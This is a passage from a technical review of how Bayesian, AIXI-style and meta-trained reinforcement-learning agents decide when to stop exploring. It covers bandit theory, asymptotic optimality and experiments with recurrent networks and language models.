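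*Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) describes the same two effects. The total information in a fixed bandit is typically limited, while in a changing bandit it can grow without limit. But information also loses its usefulness, at a rate that can differ between levers. In the paper's example, an agent chooses between two coins and earns a dollar for each head. The first coin lands heads 99% of the time. The second always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability, but a newly drawn coin replaces it with probability 0.99 at every step. An optimal agent never tosses the second coin.

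Thompson sampling, a popular method, does much worse here. It draws a possible task at random from the agent's belief and acts as if that task were the true one. In the coin example, it chooses the second coin at least 49.5% of the time and earns at most 75 cents per step, compared with 99 cents for the optimal agent. An agent can keep exploring indefinitely even when the information is useless, so persistent exploration in a changing task is not evidence that the agent is exploring well. Many algorithms for changing bandits discard old data or give it less weight, which encourages continual exploration. *Non-Stationary Contextual Bandit Learning via Neural Predictive Ensemble Sampling* (2023) criticises these methods because they often have no way to seek out information that will last.

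In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) define continual reinforcement learning problems as those in which the best agents never stop learning. They view an agent as searching through a chosen set of policies, which they call a basis. The agent has stopped learning if, from some point on, it behaves forever like a single member of that set.

In one example from Abel and colleagues, the agent faces a series of tasks that each require a different policy, and the task has a 0.001 chance of switching at every step. They ran a simple learning algorithm on ten such tasks, and it earned more reward with a constant learning rate than with one that gradually fell to zero. Both versions used the same 15% rate of random exploration throughout, so the experiment is evidence that learning should continue but doesn't test whether exploration should.

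An agent can keep learning without exploring. In another of their examples, the agent has to label objects while the correct labels may change over time. It sees the correct label after every guess, whatever it guessed, so it may have to keep learning forever but never needs to explore.

Whether a problem counts as continual also depends on the basis. In the example of the lever with a 1% chance of replacement, if the basis contains only "always pull the safe lever" and "always pull the other one", the optimal agent keeps switching between them and never stops learning. If the basis also includes the rule "return 27 steps after each 0", the same agent has nothing left to learn, but it still probes forever. Abel and colleagues accept this dependence, but argue that limits on memory and computing power narrow the choice of basis in practice.

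Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that standard practice works against continual learning because it focuses on finding an optimal policy and on tasks divided into episodes. *Position* (2026) makes a related criticism of the convention of training an agent, fixing its policy and then deploying it. But a fixed policy can still explore if it has a memory. The rule for the changing lever and the meta-trained agents described earlier are examples.

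### A stricter standard than discounted reward

An agent may also explore for longer because its designer wants a different kind of success. In 1985 Lai and Robbins studied regret, the expected reward an agent loses compared with always pulling the best lever. There is no discounting, so a mistake matters just as much late as early. They considered policies whose regret grows more slowly than any power of the number of steps *T*, whatever the levers' true payoffs are. For a lever that is not the best, they proved that the expected number of pulls must eventually be at least about

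$$\frac{\log T}{D}$$

Here *D* measures how quickly results from the lever distinguish the truth from the nearest alternative in which that lever would be best. For the noisy lever, which succeeds with probability 0.3 if it is bad and 0.7 if it is good, *D* is 0.4 × log(7/3), or 0.339. A bad lever therefore needs about 6.8 more pulls each time *T* grows tenfold.

The discounted agent's patience grows at the same rate. Each tenfold increase in its horizon adds 2.7 net failures, and a bad lever takes 2.5 pulls on average to produce one net failure. But the discounted agent always looks the same distance ahead, so it reaches its quitting point and stops. Under Lai and Robbins's standard, *T* keeps growing, and the agent has to keep going back to the lever indefinitely, though less and less often. If it quit for good, it would have some chance of abandoning a good lever, and its expected regret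 would then grow in proportion to *T*.

### AIXI and the power of the prior

AIXI, an idealised agent devised by Marcus Hutter, applies the Bayesian approach to every world that a computer program could simulate. It starts by giving each world a probability, which is exponentially lower for worlds that need longer programs to describe them. It then updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each observation, and plans the actions that maximise expected reward (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026, *From AGI to ASI*). No computer can run AIXI exactly, but researchers use it as a theoretical limit on what an intelligent agent could do.

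Like other Bayes-optimal agents, AIXI explores only for the sake of later reward, and Genewein and colleagues write that it "naturally stops exploring" once it is sufficiently certain about its environment. It can also stop much earlier. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains that AIXI learns to predict the results of actions it takes, but generally not the results of actions it doesn't take. If its prior makes an untried action look bad, AIXI may never collect the evidence that would correct this.

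Leike and Hutter took this to an extreme with a "dogmatic prior". They choose any computable policy, such as always repeating the same action, and imagine a world that behaves normally while the agent follows it. If the agent ever does anything else, it receives zero reward from then on. The prior gives this "hell" hypothesis most of the probability and spreads the rest over all possible worlds, so the true world always has some probability.

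Suppose rewards lie on a scale from 0 to 1, and the prior gives the hell hypothesis a probability of about 99%. The expected reward for deviating from the chosen policy is then at most about 0.01, even if the other hypotheses promise perfect reward. So the agent follows the policy as long as it expects to earn more than that by doing so. It never gets evidence against the hell hypothesis, because that hypothesis makes the same predictions as the ordinary ones while the agent obeys. If the policy is to repeat one action, the agent never explores.

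Leike and Hutter designed this prior to cause trouble, so a typical agent may not behave this way. Their example still shows that intelligence and unlimited computing power do not guarantee exploration. An agent that expects exploration to be disastrous has a good reason to avoid it, and so misses the evidence that it is wrong.

A less extreme prior can also end exploration. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives no reward until some unknown step *i*, and a reward of 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to action 1 never giving a reward, and 1/[2(*i* + 1)(*i* + 2)] to each starting step *i* = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

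At step 0 there is a 25% chance that action 1 already pays. On a scale where 1 means the highest reward for ever, trying it once and returning to action 0 if it fails is worth

$$0.25\times 1+0.75\times 0.9\times 0.5=0.5875$$

Never trying it is worth 0.5, so the agent should explore. Now suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that it will never pay rises to 102/103. Even if the agent could be sure of the highest reward for ever in all other cases, a further attempt would be worth at most

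$$\frac{102}{103}\times 0.45+\frac{1}{103}\times 1=0.455$$

This is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries action 1 again. By the same calculation, a failure at any step from 9 onwards is enough to make it stop. Action 0 provides no evidence about action 1, so the agent stops for good while still uncertain, as with the noisy lever.

In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) tested rough approximations of these agents in small mazes. The main maze was a 10 × 10 grid with one hidden dispenser, which gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 on each step the agent spent there. One version of the approximate AIXI knew the layout and was uncertain only about the dispenser's location. Once it found the dispenser, it had nothing more to learn and stayed there. The other version treated each tile as a separate unknown, so finding one dispenser did not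 rule out better ones elsewhere. It explored considerably more of the maze and sometimes left a dispenser to keep searching.

Both versions effectively stopped exploring after about 150 steps. They planned only six steps ahead and estimated the value of each plan by random simulation, so weak planning could partly explain the early stop. It is also unclear how the extra exploration affected reward. Aslanides and colleagues report that the agent with the broader model did significantly better, but *AIXIJS*, Aslanides's 2016 thesis on the same software, reports that it did worse. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that an agent explores for longer when its prior leaves more to discover after the first success.

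### Agents that must try everything

Some theorists want an agent that eventually does well in any computable world, whatever its prior. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such world, the expected future reward from its policy approaches the best achievable from its current situation, with probability 1. Weak asymptotic optimality requires this only on average over time. Orseau proved that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal.

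Cohen and colleagues proved that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must keep exploring. If a kind of situation recurs forever and a program can recognise it, then for any computable plan and any number of steps, the agent must infinitely often follow the plan for that many steps, starting from that kind of situation.

To see why, suppose the agent tries the plan only a finite number of times. In another computable world, one more attempt would bring the highest possible reward forever. That world has been identical to the agent's so far, so the agent has no evidence against being in it. If it is in that world and never makes the attempt, it falls short of the best achievable reward, which breaks the guarantee.

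The proof requires the assumption that, in the true world, no course of action brings the agent close to the highest reward for the rest of time. Cohen, Catt and Hutter call this assumption No Heaven. Without it, an agent that had reached such a state could safely stop exploring, because no alternative could be better.

The result implies that endless exploration can be dangerous. Suppose the agent repeatedly faces recognisable situations in which some plan would destroy it with at least a fixed positive probability. An agent that tries everything infinitely often will try that plan too, and with probability 1 it will eventually be destroyed. It can escape only if such opportunities disappear. The paper calls this incapacitation, because an agent that can no longer harm itself has usually lost much of its power to act. A slightly weaker version of the result holds for weakly asymptotically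 optimal agents.

Much work in reinforcement learning avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can always get back to any state from any other, so no mistake is permanent and simple exploration methods are enough. In the real world some mistakes are permanent, so Cohen, Catt and Hutter consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when it judges that exploring further isn't worth the risk. They propose an alternative agent, Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor and calls on the mentor with a probability that falls to zero.

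In this theorem, endless exploration follows from requiring the agent to succeed in every computable world. An agent that maximises expected discounted reward need not meet that requirement, however capable it is, so the theorem gives no reason to think it would try everything. An agent can also explore infinitely often but very rarely. If it explores with probability 1/*t* at step *t*, it never stops for good, but it explores only about 14 times on average in its first million steps and 21 times in its first billion.

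### Information as the goal

A knowledge-seeking agent pursues information instead of external reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes two kinds. An information-seeking agent tries to reduce its uncertainty about which world it is in, while an entropy-seeking agent prefers observations that it considers unlikely. The two behave alike in a deterministic world but differ when there is a source of random noise. Noise stays hard to predict, so it attracts an entropy-seeking agent forever, even though the agent learns nothing from it.

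Aslanides and colleagues saw this difference when they added a tile that produced random observations to their mazes. The entropy-seeking agents got stuck on it, while the information-seeking agent kept exploring. With the simple model, the information-seeking agent had nothing left to learn once it found the dispenser. All actions were then equally worthless to it, so it wandered at random, which an observer who recorded only its movements might have mistaken for exploration. With the broader model, they found that the agent was still motivated to explore long after it had visited every reachable tile, because repeated visits continued to refine its estimates.

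Even an information-seeking agent may have only a finite amount to learn, limited by the entropy of its prior, which measures its initial uncertainty. If there are eight equally likely worlds, the entropy is three bits, so the agent can expect to gain at most three bits by identifying the true one. Suppose it explores in bursts and starts a burst only when it expects to gain at least 0.1 bits from it. The expected number of bursts is then at most 30, however long the agent lives. The same reasoning works for an infinite list of possible worlds, as long as the prior's entropy is finite.

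BayesExp, an agent designed by Lattimore, compares the information it expects to gain by exploring with a threshold that gradually falls towards zero. If the expected gain is above the threshold, the agent explores for a period. Otherwise it takes one step to maximise reward and checks again. With a finite-entropy prior, the periods of exploration become less and less frequent, but the falling threshold keeps the agent from ignoring small but important uncertainties for ever. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal.

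*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduced a related agent called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq considers "expeditions" of every length, each planned to reveal as much as possible. The chance that it takes the next action of an *m*-step expedition is proportional to the expected information gain, up to a maximum of 1/[*m*²(*m* + 1)], so it follows long expeditions less often. The paper proved that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal as long as it does not become more and more farsighted, a condition that any constant discount factor meets.

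Inq's prior has finite entropy, so its expected information gain tends to zero, and so does the probability that it explores. The later theorem also requires Inq to try everything infinitely often. These are compatible because infinitely many attempts can together provide only a finite amount of information. Inq's designers gave complicated worlds slightly less weight than AIXI's usual prior does, specifically to keep the entropy finite.

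The limit applies to learning the laws that govern the agent's world, not to tracking what is happening in it. The agent with the changing lever knew from the start how often new levers arrived and how likely they were to be good, so an information-seeking agent of the kind Leike describes would have nothing to learn. The reward-seeking agent would still check the lever 27 steps after every failure, forever, because its reward depends on which lever is in place now. In a changing world, a reward-seeking agent can therefore keep gathering information after an information-seeking agent has stopped.

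## Do small meta-trained networks stop?

Small meta-trained networks stop probing, at least when the task resembles their training tasks and each probe loses reward. Most of the evidence comes from bandits and small mazes, and much of it is indirect because the experimenters compared rewards instead of counting probes. The agents in the previous two sections computed their beliefs exactly, but a trained network has only its learned weights, so it isn't obvious that it should behave like them.

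### Why training should produce an agent that stops

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why a meta-trained network might stop exploring once uncertainty is resolved. Prediction is the simplest case. Suppose a trainer picks a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, tosses it repeatedly, and trains a network to predict each toss. The trainer never tells the network the coin's chance of heads. Over many coins, about two thirds of the sequences that start with heads have heads again on the second toss, so the network minimises its error by predicting heads with probability 2/3 after one head. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Training approximates it by averaging over tasks, without anyone programming the rule into the network.

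The same reasoning works for rewards. The trainer drew the tasks at random, so among training episodes that share a particular history of pulls and results, each possible task appears with its posterior probability. The average reward that follows an action in those episodes is therefore the expected reward under the correct belief. If training finds the policy with the highest average total reward, that policy is Bayes-optimal for the training distribution.

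A fully trained agent should therefore probe only when the expected gain in later reward exceeds the immediate loss. Its prior comes from how often each task appeared in training, and its horizon from the training objective. It should sometimes give up on a good lever, as the ideal agent did in the noisy-lever example. But training does not favour either of two actions with the same expected total reward, so the agent could keep probing indefinitely if it loses nothing by doing so. The objective also does not determine what the agent does after a history that never occurred in training.

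Training an agent differently should change how it stops exploring. Ortega and colleagues show that if the trainer knows the best action in each task, training the agent to imitate it produces a Thompson sampler, which chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one. After two net failures on the noisy lever, the Bayes-optimal agent quits, but a Thompson sampler still pulls the lever 15.5% of the time, even on the last pull of an episode, when it can no longer use the result. It explores less as the evidence accumulates but never stops completely.

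All this assumes that training finds the best policy, which Ortega and colleagues call "a very strong assumption". The network may have too little memory, or the training algorithm may produce a worse policy. In the worst case, the number of different histories the network must handle grows exponentially with episode length.

### Two levers and twenty pulls

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the prediction on recurrent networks, using four kinds of two-lever bandit. In the simplest, each lever had its own success probability, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and a success earned a reward of 1. An episode lasted 20 pulls and the discount factor was 0.95. The benchmark was a policy that always pulled the lever with the highest Gittins index.

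Across ten training runs, each tested on 500 episodes, the networks earned almost exactly as much as the benchmark. In the paper's example episodes, the network's choices settled on the better lever. Those episodes lasted 30 pulls, ten more than any in training, and the behaviour continued to the end.

Mikulik and colleagues compared rewards because a bandit can have several optimal policies, and comparing choices directly would count harmless differences as errors. But comparing rewards can't detect a probe that loses nothing, and it is insensitive to probes that lose very little. In the simplest bandit, the two success probabilities are within 0.1 of each other in 19% of episodes. In those episodes, an extra pull of the worse lever loses 0.05 on average, so five needless pulls would lose only 0.25 from a total reward of about 10.

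Two details of the comparison add to the uncertainty. The networks were trained on discounted rewards but scored on undiscounted totals, so a network that explored slightly too long for its discount factor might score no worse. The benchmark, the Gittins index, is exactly optimal only when there is no deadline, so it may explore too much near the end of an episode.

These effects are small compared with what a network would lose by never settling on one lever. Pulling the two levers at random earns 3.3 less over 20 pulls than always pulling the better one. The results therefore rule out continued probing at a substantial loss, but the networks could still be probing occasionally at little loss.

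Mikulik and colleagues also compared the trained networks' memory with that of an optimal agent. For the simplest bandit, an optimal agent needs to remember only the number of successes and failures on each lever. The researchers trained a second network to translate one agent's memory into the other's, then checked whether the translated memory led to equally good choices. Translating the trained network's memory into the optimal agent's worked well, but the reverse did not always work. They suspect the trained network keeps details that the optimal agent discards, such as the order of the results.

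This is weak evidence that training gave the network something like a belief. In the bandits, an untrained network's memory was often about as easy to translate, probably because a large random network ends up in a different state after every history. The match in rewards is better evidence, since it required training.

### A hidden goal on a grid

In a search task, the agent's uncertainty can disappear in a single step. In *VARIBAD*, Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) placed an agent in the corner of a 5 × 5 grid, with a goal in an unknown cell away from that corner. Each step on the goal earned 1 and every other step lost 0.1. After each 15-step episode, the agent went back to the start, but the goal stayed where it was. Training maximised the total reward over four episodes.

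Their agent, variBAD, has two main parts. One learns to predict rewards and movements, and uses the agent's experience to estimate which task it faces and how uncertain that estimate is. The other is trained on reward and chooses actions using the estimate and the agent's current position. Neither part receives a bonus for exploring. Zintgraf and colleagues write that a Bayes-optimal agent reduces its uncertainty "only insofar as doing so helps maximise expected return", and variBAD is meant to approximate such an agent.

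In an example run that the variBAD paper describes as representative, the agent searched the cells it hadn't yet visited and predicted no reward in those it had. Once it found the goal, the variance of its estimate dropped close to zero. The paper also compares average rewards over all possible goals with those of an agent that knew the goal's position from the start. The Bayes-optimal agent matched this informed agent from the second episode and variBAD did so from the third, while posterior sampling needed six episodes. Posterior sampling, the equivalent of Thompson sampling for tasks like this one, picks a possible goal at random, takes the shortest route there and then picks another, so it often crosses cells it has already checked.

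The agent stops searching because it has found the goal, not because a fixed time has passed. But this is about the easiest possible test of stopping. Each task has only one goal, so once the agent finds it there is nothing left to learn, and leaving it for one step lowers the reward from 1 to −0.1. Any agent that had learned to prefer the higher reward would stay, even if it had never weighed the value of information. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the agent searches efficiently and stops when no uncertainty remains, but it does not test whether a network can stop while some uncertainty remains, as the ideal agent does with the noisy lever.

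### A language model trained on reward

The experiments by Rentschler and Roberts are more recent and used a larger network, Llama 3.2 3B, a language model with about three billion weights. They fine-tuned it to estimate the value of each action, using records of random play. The random play supplied varied experience, but nothing in the objective rewarded exploration. On the three-lever bandit, where random play scores 0 and perfect play scores 1, the results for tasks of different lengths were:

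| Average rounds per task | Trained model | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.07 |

The model's lead over Thompson sampling is largest when tasks last three rounds on average. This could be because the model learned to probe less when it had little time to use the results, whereas Thompson sampling ignores the time left. But the scores don't measure how often the model probes, and its three-round score is uncertain by about ±0.08.

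The model's score collapsed only when its memory was cut to 32 tokens. It still scored 0.79 with 256 tokens, 0.57 with 128 and 0.55 with 64. A model that can't store enough results can't identify which lever to settle on. If such a model keeps switching levers, the cause is probably its limited memory, and the switching would not be evidence of a lasting tendency to seek information.

The most direct evidence on stopping seems to be the entropy of the model's choices, which measures how evenly they are spread. Entropy is zero if the model always picks the same lever and 1.58 bits if it picks three levers equally often. Rentschler and Roberts ran the model many times on the same bandit, each time after a different stretch of random earlier play, and compared its choices across runs. The choices varied a lot at first and became more alike as the model gained experience.

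This model was trained only on the current round's reward, yet it scored about as well as the one with credit for later rounds. If its choices vary only because its outputs shift with its recent history, as Rentschler and Roberts suggest, the fall in entropy needn't reflect any decision to stop exploring. An agent that always picks the lever with the highest estimated reward would show the same fall without ever considering what a probe might reveal. When it has little evidence about the current bandit, its estimates depend largely on the random play that came before, which differs between runs. As evidence accumulates, the estimates converge across runs, and so do the choices.

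The ideal agent can produce the opposite pattern. In the noisy-lever example, it starts with the noisy lever in every run, so the entropy across runs is zero. If the lever is good, the agent eventually abandons it in 18% of runs because of bad luck and stays with it in the rest. Entropy across runs therefore rises to 0.69 bits, even though every probe and every decision to quit was deliberate.

The task by Wang and colleagues would be a better test than the bandits Rentschler and Roberts used, because it has an informative lever and those bandits did not. A model that maximizes only the current round's reward should avoid that lever, while one that explores to gain information should pull it once and then stop.

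In one grid from Rentschler and Roberts's maze experiments, over ten trials, the agent spent about 9% of its steps in hazardous holes during the first three episodes and 0.2% from the eighth episode onwards, so it had clearly learned to avoid them. But even in the later episodes it spent 73% of its steps in the starting cell and the one next to it, and Rentschler and Roberts report that in some runs it wasted time walking into walls. An agent that keeps moving without getting anywhere may be acting badly, so its movements alone are not evidence that it is still exploring.

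### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

Hoppmann and Scholz trace a line from the small recurrent networks of 2016 to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which has up to about 500 million weights. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained the agent in a simulated three-dimensional world where tasks can have hidden rules about what happens when objects touch. The world reset after each trial, which lasted 10 to 40 seconds, but the agent kept its memory, so it could apply what it had learned to the next one.

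In one task the agent had not trained on, it spent the first trial or two trying different combinations of objects. After it found one that worked, it used later trials to collect and combine the right objects more efficiently. When it had eight trials, its score in the last one was close to that of an agent fine-tuned on the test tasks. Bauer and colleagues saw the same pattern in many other test tasks.

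This looks like variBAD's behaviour on a larger scale, but the evidence that exploration stops is less precise, because Bauer and colleagues describe the change from recordings and scores without counting how often the agent tried something new. Looking for a faster way to finish may also involve exploration. The agent also received information about the trial and the time, so its change in behaviour could partly follow a learned schedule.

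The agent's scores also levelled off because its training had not prepared it to use extra trials, though this could look like satiation. Agents trained with one to six trials per task did not improve beyond 13 trials. When Bauer and colleagues trained agents with up to 24 trials, those agents performed much better in the later trials, especially with a longer memory, so the first agents had still had more to gain.

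### Later replications and failures

*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) repeated the two-lever comparison and added harder tasks, including some where gathering information directly reduces the agent's reward. In the Tiger task, one door hides a treasure worth 10 points and the other hides a tiger that loses the agent 100. The agent can give up 1 point to listen for the tiger, but what it hears is sometimes wrong.

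The Tiger task is well suited to studying stopping. If each report is right 85% of the time, the task ends when the agent opens a door, and there is no discounting, the best policy is to listen until the reports for one door outnumber those for the other by three. With a lead of two, the agent is 97% sure, but opening the door is worth 6.7 on average, compared with 7.8 for listening again. With a lead of three, it is 99.5% sure, and opening the door is worth 9.4, compared with 8.6 for listening. The agent should then stop, even though a small risk remains. The number of reports it needs varies by chance, so an experimenter can tell whether it responds to the evidence or just listens a fixed number of times.

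Kuo and colleagues compared ordinary meta-RL with a version that also learned to predict upcoming observations and rewards. Both versions could reach optimal policies in the easier tasks, but only the version with prediction did so in the tasks that most required active information seeking. One of these tasks was a variant of the eleven-lever bandit, which they describe as having less structured feedback than the original by Wang and colleagues.

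This failure affects how to interpret the other results, because a network that never learned to probe also makes no late probes. If researchers measured only the end of each episode, they would count that network as having stopped. Evidence of stopping therefore has to include evidence that the network probed first.

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler*, studied transformers trained to name the best action after seeing a record of play. In theory, this training should produce a Thompson sampler. If a network chooses by sampling from its belief about a fixed bandit, reordering the same results should not change its choice probabilities. But reordering did change these networks' probabilities in three kinds of bandit, even when their performance closely tracked that of Thompson sampling.

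These networks learned from correct answers instead of reward, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the agents that Mikulik and colleagues trained. But it confirms that a network can earn nearly as much reward as a Bayesian agent without treating evidence the same way. Such a network might stop exploring after one sequence of results but continue after another that contains the same evidence.

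### When the test tasks differ from the training tasks

Most of these experiments tested networks on tasks from the training distribution. There is good evidence that successfully trained networks stop exploring on such tasks when probing loses reward. The theory that predicts this also gives a reason to expect mistakes on tasks outside that distribution, because training fixes the network's prior.

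*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations* (2026) has an example from prediction, without exploration. Transformers received a description of each task and some worked examples. When the descriptions were as reliable in testing as in training, the networks used them almost as well as an ideal predictor. But networks trained on descriptions that were right 90% of the time still discounted them when every description in the test was right. For these networks, a description replaced only 60% as many worked examples as it would have for an ideal predictor.

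A similar error could make an agent stop at the wrong time. Suppose a network learned the best policy for the noisy lever on tasks where half the levers were good, and now faces tasks where 90% are good. It would still quit after two net failures, even though the lever would then have a 62% chance of being good. The best policy for the new tasks would be to quit after five net failures. If only 10% of the levers were good, the best policy would be never to try one, but the network would still test a lever in every new task.

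## What makes small trained agents explore for longer

A trained network gets its prior and its horizon from its training, so a trainer should be able to make it explore for longer, or not at all, by changing the tasks. Lange and Sprekeler (2020) tested this on small recurrent networks in *Learning Not to Learn*, counting probes instead of only comparing rewards.

### When the best plan is not to explore

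Their bandit has two levers, one of which always pays 0. The other has an average reward μ that stays fixed for the *T* pulls of an episode, which they call the agent's lifetime. They draw a new μ for each episode from a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation σ_p. Each pull of this lever adds noise with standard deviation σ_l. The uncertain lever is worse than the safe one on average, so the first pull of it is always exploration.

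The spread σ_p determines how much the agent can gain by exploring. If σ_p is 0.5, the uncertain lever is better in only 2.3% of episodes. Even if a single pull revealed μ exactly, that pull would lose 1 on average, and knowing μ would add only 0.42 over the other 99 pulls of a 100-pull lifetime. The pull would be worthwhile only in a lifetime of at least 237 pulls. If σ_p is 2, the uncertain lever is better in 31% of episodes, and the agent can gain far more.

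The noise σ_l determines how many pulls it takes to find out. Lange and Sprekeler consider an agent that pulls the uncertain lever *n* times and then keeps to whichever lever looks better. The best number of exploratory pulls is

$$n^{*}=\arg\max_n\left\{-n+(T-n)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\hat\mu_n,0)\right]\right\}$$

where μ̂_n is the agent's estimate of μ after *n* pulls, taking its prior into account. The first term is the expected loss while exploring. The second is the expected reward from the remaining pulls, when the agent uses the uncertain lever only if its estimate is positive. For a spread of 2 and a lifetime of 100 pulls, the formula gives:

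| Noise (σ_l) | Best number of exploratory pulls | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 26.9 |
| 5 | 8 | 12.8 |
| 8 | 9 | 3.4 |
| 9.5 | 8 | 0.2 |
| 9.7 | 0 | 0 |

As noise increases, the best number of exploratory pulls first rises, because each pull provides less information, and then drops straight from 8 to 0. With this much noise, one or two pulls would help little because they would hardly ever change the agent's choice.

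According to the formula, the noise at which exploring stops being worthwhile grows with the square root of the lifetime, so an agent with 400 pulls should explore up to a noise of about 19. Away from this boundary, extra time has a smaller effect. With a noise of 2, a lifetime ten times as long raises the best number of exploratory pulls from 4 to 15.

The formula gives the best plan among those that fix the number of exploratory pulls in advance. A Bayes-optimal agent can do better by using early results to decide how long to continue. For example, at a noise of 9.7, the best fixed plan is never to explore. But an agent earns about 3 on average if it pulls the uncertain lever four times, gives up if its estimate of μ is below about −0.8, and otherwise pulls it four more times before choosing. The boundary for a fully adaptive agent is therefore at a higher noise, so a network that explored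 slightly beyond the formula's boundary would not be making a mistake.

Lange and Sprekeler defend the fixed length of exploration by arguing that a network can memorise the safe lever's reward, so it needs to explore only the other lever. That explains why the exploration comes first, but not why its length should be fixed.

### What the networks learned

Lange and Sprekeler trained networks across a grid of spreads and noise levels, for several lifetimes. They tested the networks on bandits whose uncertain lever had a true average of −1, and counted how often each one pulled it. As the formula predicts, the networks fell into two groups, and the boundary between them shifted with lifetime. Some networks tried the uncertain lever at first and then settled on a lever, while others always took the safe lever, even in test episodes where the uncertain one was better.

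Training included a bonus for random choices, and the researchers reduced this bonus to a small fraction of its starting value but not to zero. The bonus cannot explain the main result, because networks on one side of the boundary stopped exploring despite it.

Close to the boundary, the strategy a network learned depended on its random starting weights. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks that differed only in these weights, on a task where exploring was slightly better. Some never pulled the uncertain lever, while the rest explored by widely varying amounts. Farther from the boundary, all 1,000 networks learned similar strategies.

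The two groups probably arise because probing helps only if the network also uses what the probes reveal. Until a network has learned to use the results, probing loses reward, so training discourages it. Once the network stops probing, it has no results to learn from. Training can then get stuck on never exploring, even when exploring would earn more. A network's failure to explore is therefore poor evidence that exploration was not worthwhile, and an average over many networks can describe a behaviour that few of them show.

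### Three rewards in a maze

Lange and Sprekeler also trained networks in a 6 × 6 grid with three rewards. The smallest was always in the same place, the medium one could be in any of 5 cells, and the largest could be in any of 11 cells along the far edges. All three stayed in place during an episode, but the agent could not see them. Whenever it reached a reward, it collected it and went back to the starting corner, so it could collect the same reward repeatedly.

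Agents with short training lifetimes walked repeatedly to the small reward, even in test episodes of 100 steps. Agents with longer training lifetimes searched for the medium reward, and those with still longer ones searched for the large reward. The three example agents had training lifetimes of 10, 20 and 50 steps. Once an agent had found the large reward, it stopped searching and took a shorter route to it from then on.

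The maze is better evidence on stopping than the 5 × 5 grid used to test variBAD, which had only one goal to find. In the maze, an agent with a long lifetime passed up a reward it could have taken immediately, searched for a better one and stopped when it found it. But that large reward was the best available, so the agent had nothing left to search for. The maze does not show whether an agent would also stop at the medium reward when it had too little time left to find the large one.

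### Did the agents learn a value or a schedule?

Lange and Sprekeler gave their networks the current time step as an input, so the networks could have learned to stop exploring after a fixed number of pulls, such as eight, rather than in response to the evidence.

In the bandit, the networks settled on different levers in different episodes, so the evidence clearly affected which lever they chose after exploring. It is less clear whether it affected when they stopped exploring. The published counts are averages, and a network that always explored for eight pulls could have the same average as one that explored for four pulls after bad results and twelve after good ones.

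The agents' behaviour in the maze hints that they tracked more than time. Near the end of an episode, they recognised when they could no longer reach the reward they had been collecting and went to the small one nearby. The right moment to switch depends on how far away the first reward is, which varies from maze to maze. An agent that switched earlier when that reward was farther away would be weighing time against distance. Lange and Sprekeler show that agents switch near the end of an episode but do not report how the timing varies with distance.

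They also tested maze agents on lifetimes different from the one used in training. Reward per step fell as the difference grew, whether the new lifetime was shorter or longer. Each agent had trained on a single lifetime, so it had no chance to learn how the value of a probe depends on the time available. Even an agent that had learned the right values for 20 steps could fail at 100, so the drop in reward doesn't show that the agents had learned only a schedule. A fairer test would be to train one network on many lifetimes, give it the lifetime of each episode as input, and then evaluate it on lifetimes it had not seen.

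The result still matters in practice. Lange and Sprekeler point out that a designer who wants a robot to adapt quickly and so avoid damage may train it with a short lifetime. The robot may then explore too little to find the best way to do its job, even if it later has plenty of time.

### Does exploration resume when the task changes?

An ideal agent should keep checking an abandoned option if that option may have improved. Testing whether trained agents do this requires a change that they can discover only by trying the option again. Several experiments on changing tasks don't include such a change.

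Wang and colleagues trained networks on two levers whose chances of giving a reward always added up to 1. The chances changed slowly in some episodes and quickly in others, and the network received no signal of which type of episode it was in. The trained network collected more reward than Thompson sampling and relied more on recent results when changes were fast. But each lever's results also revealed the other lever's chances, so the network could detect a change while pulling only the lever it preferred.

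*MELD* (2020) has a similar limitation. A simulated running robot was trained on episodes with one target speed each, then had to match three in a row within a single episode. It adapted to each new target within a few steps. In the usual form of this task, the reward depends on the gap between the robot's speed and the target, so the robot can detect a change from the reward alone.

*Biologically plausible gated recurrent neural networks for working memory and learning-to-learn* includes a reversal task in which the better of two levers becomes the worse one at the start of each 100-pull episode. One example network chose the better lever on 99.8% of pulls, or one mistake every five episodes. It seems to have anticipated most reversals, because a network that waited for bad results after each reversal would have made at least one mistake per episode. When the levers' chances of reward were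 instead set at random at the start of each episode, an example network made about three mistakes per 100 pulls, because it had to find out which lever was better.

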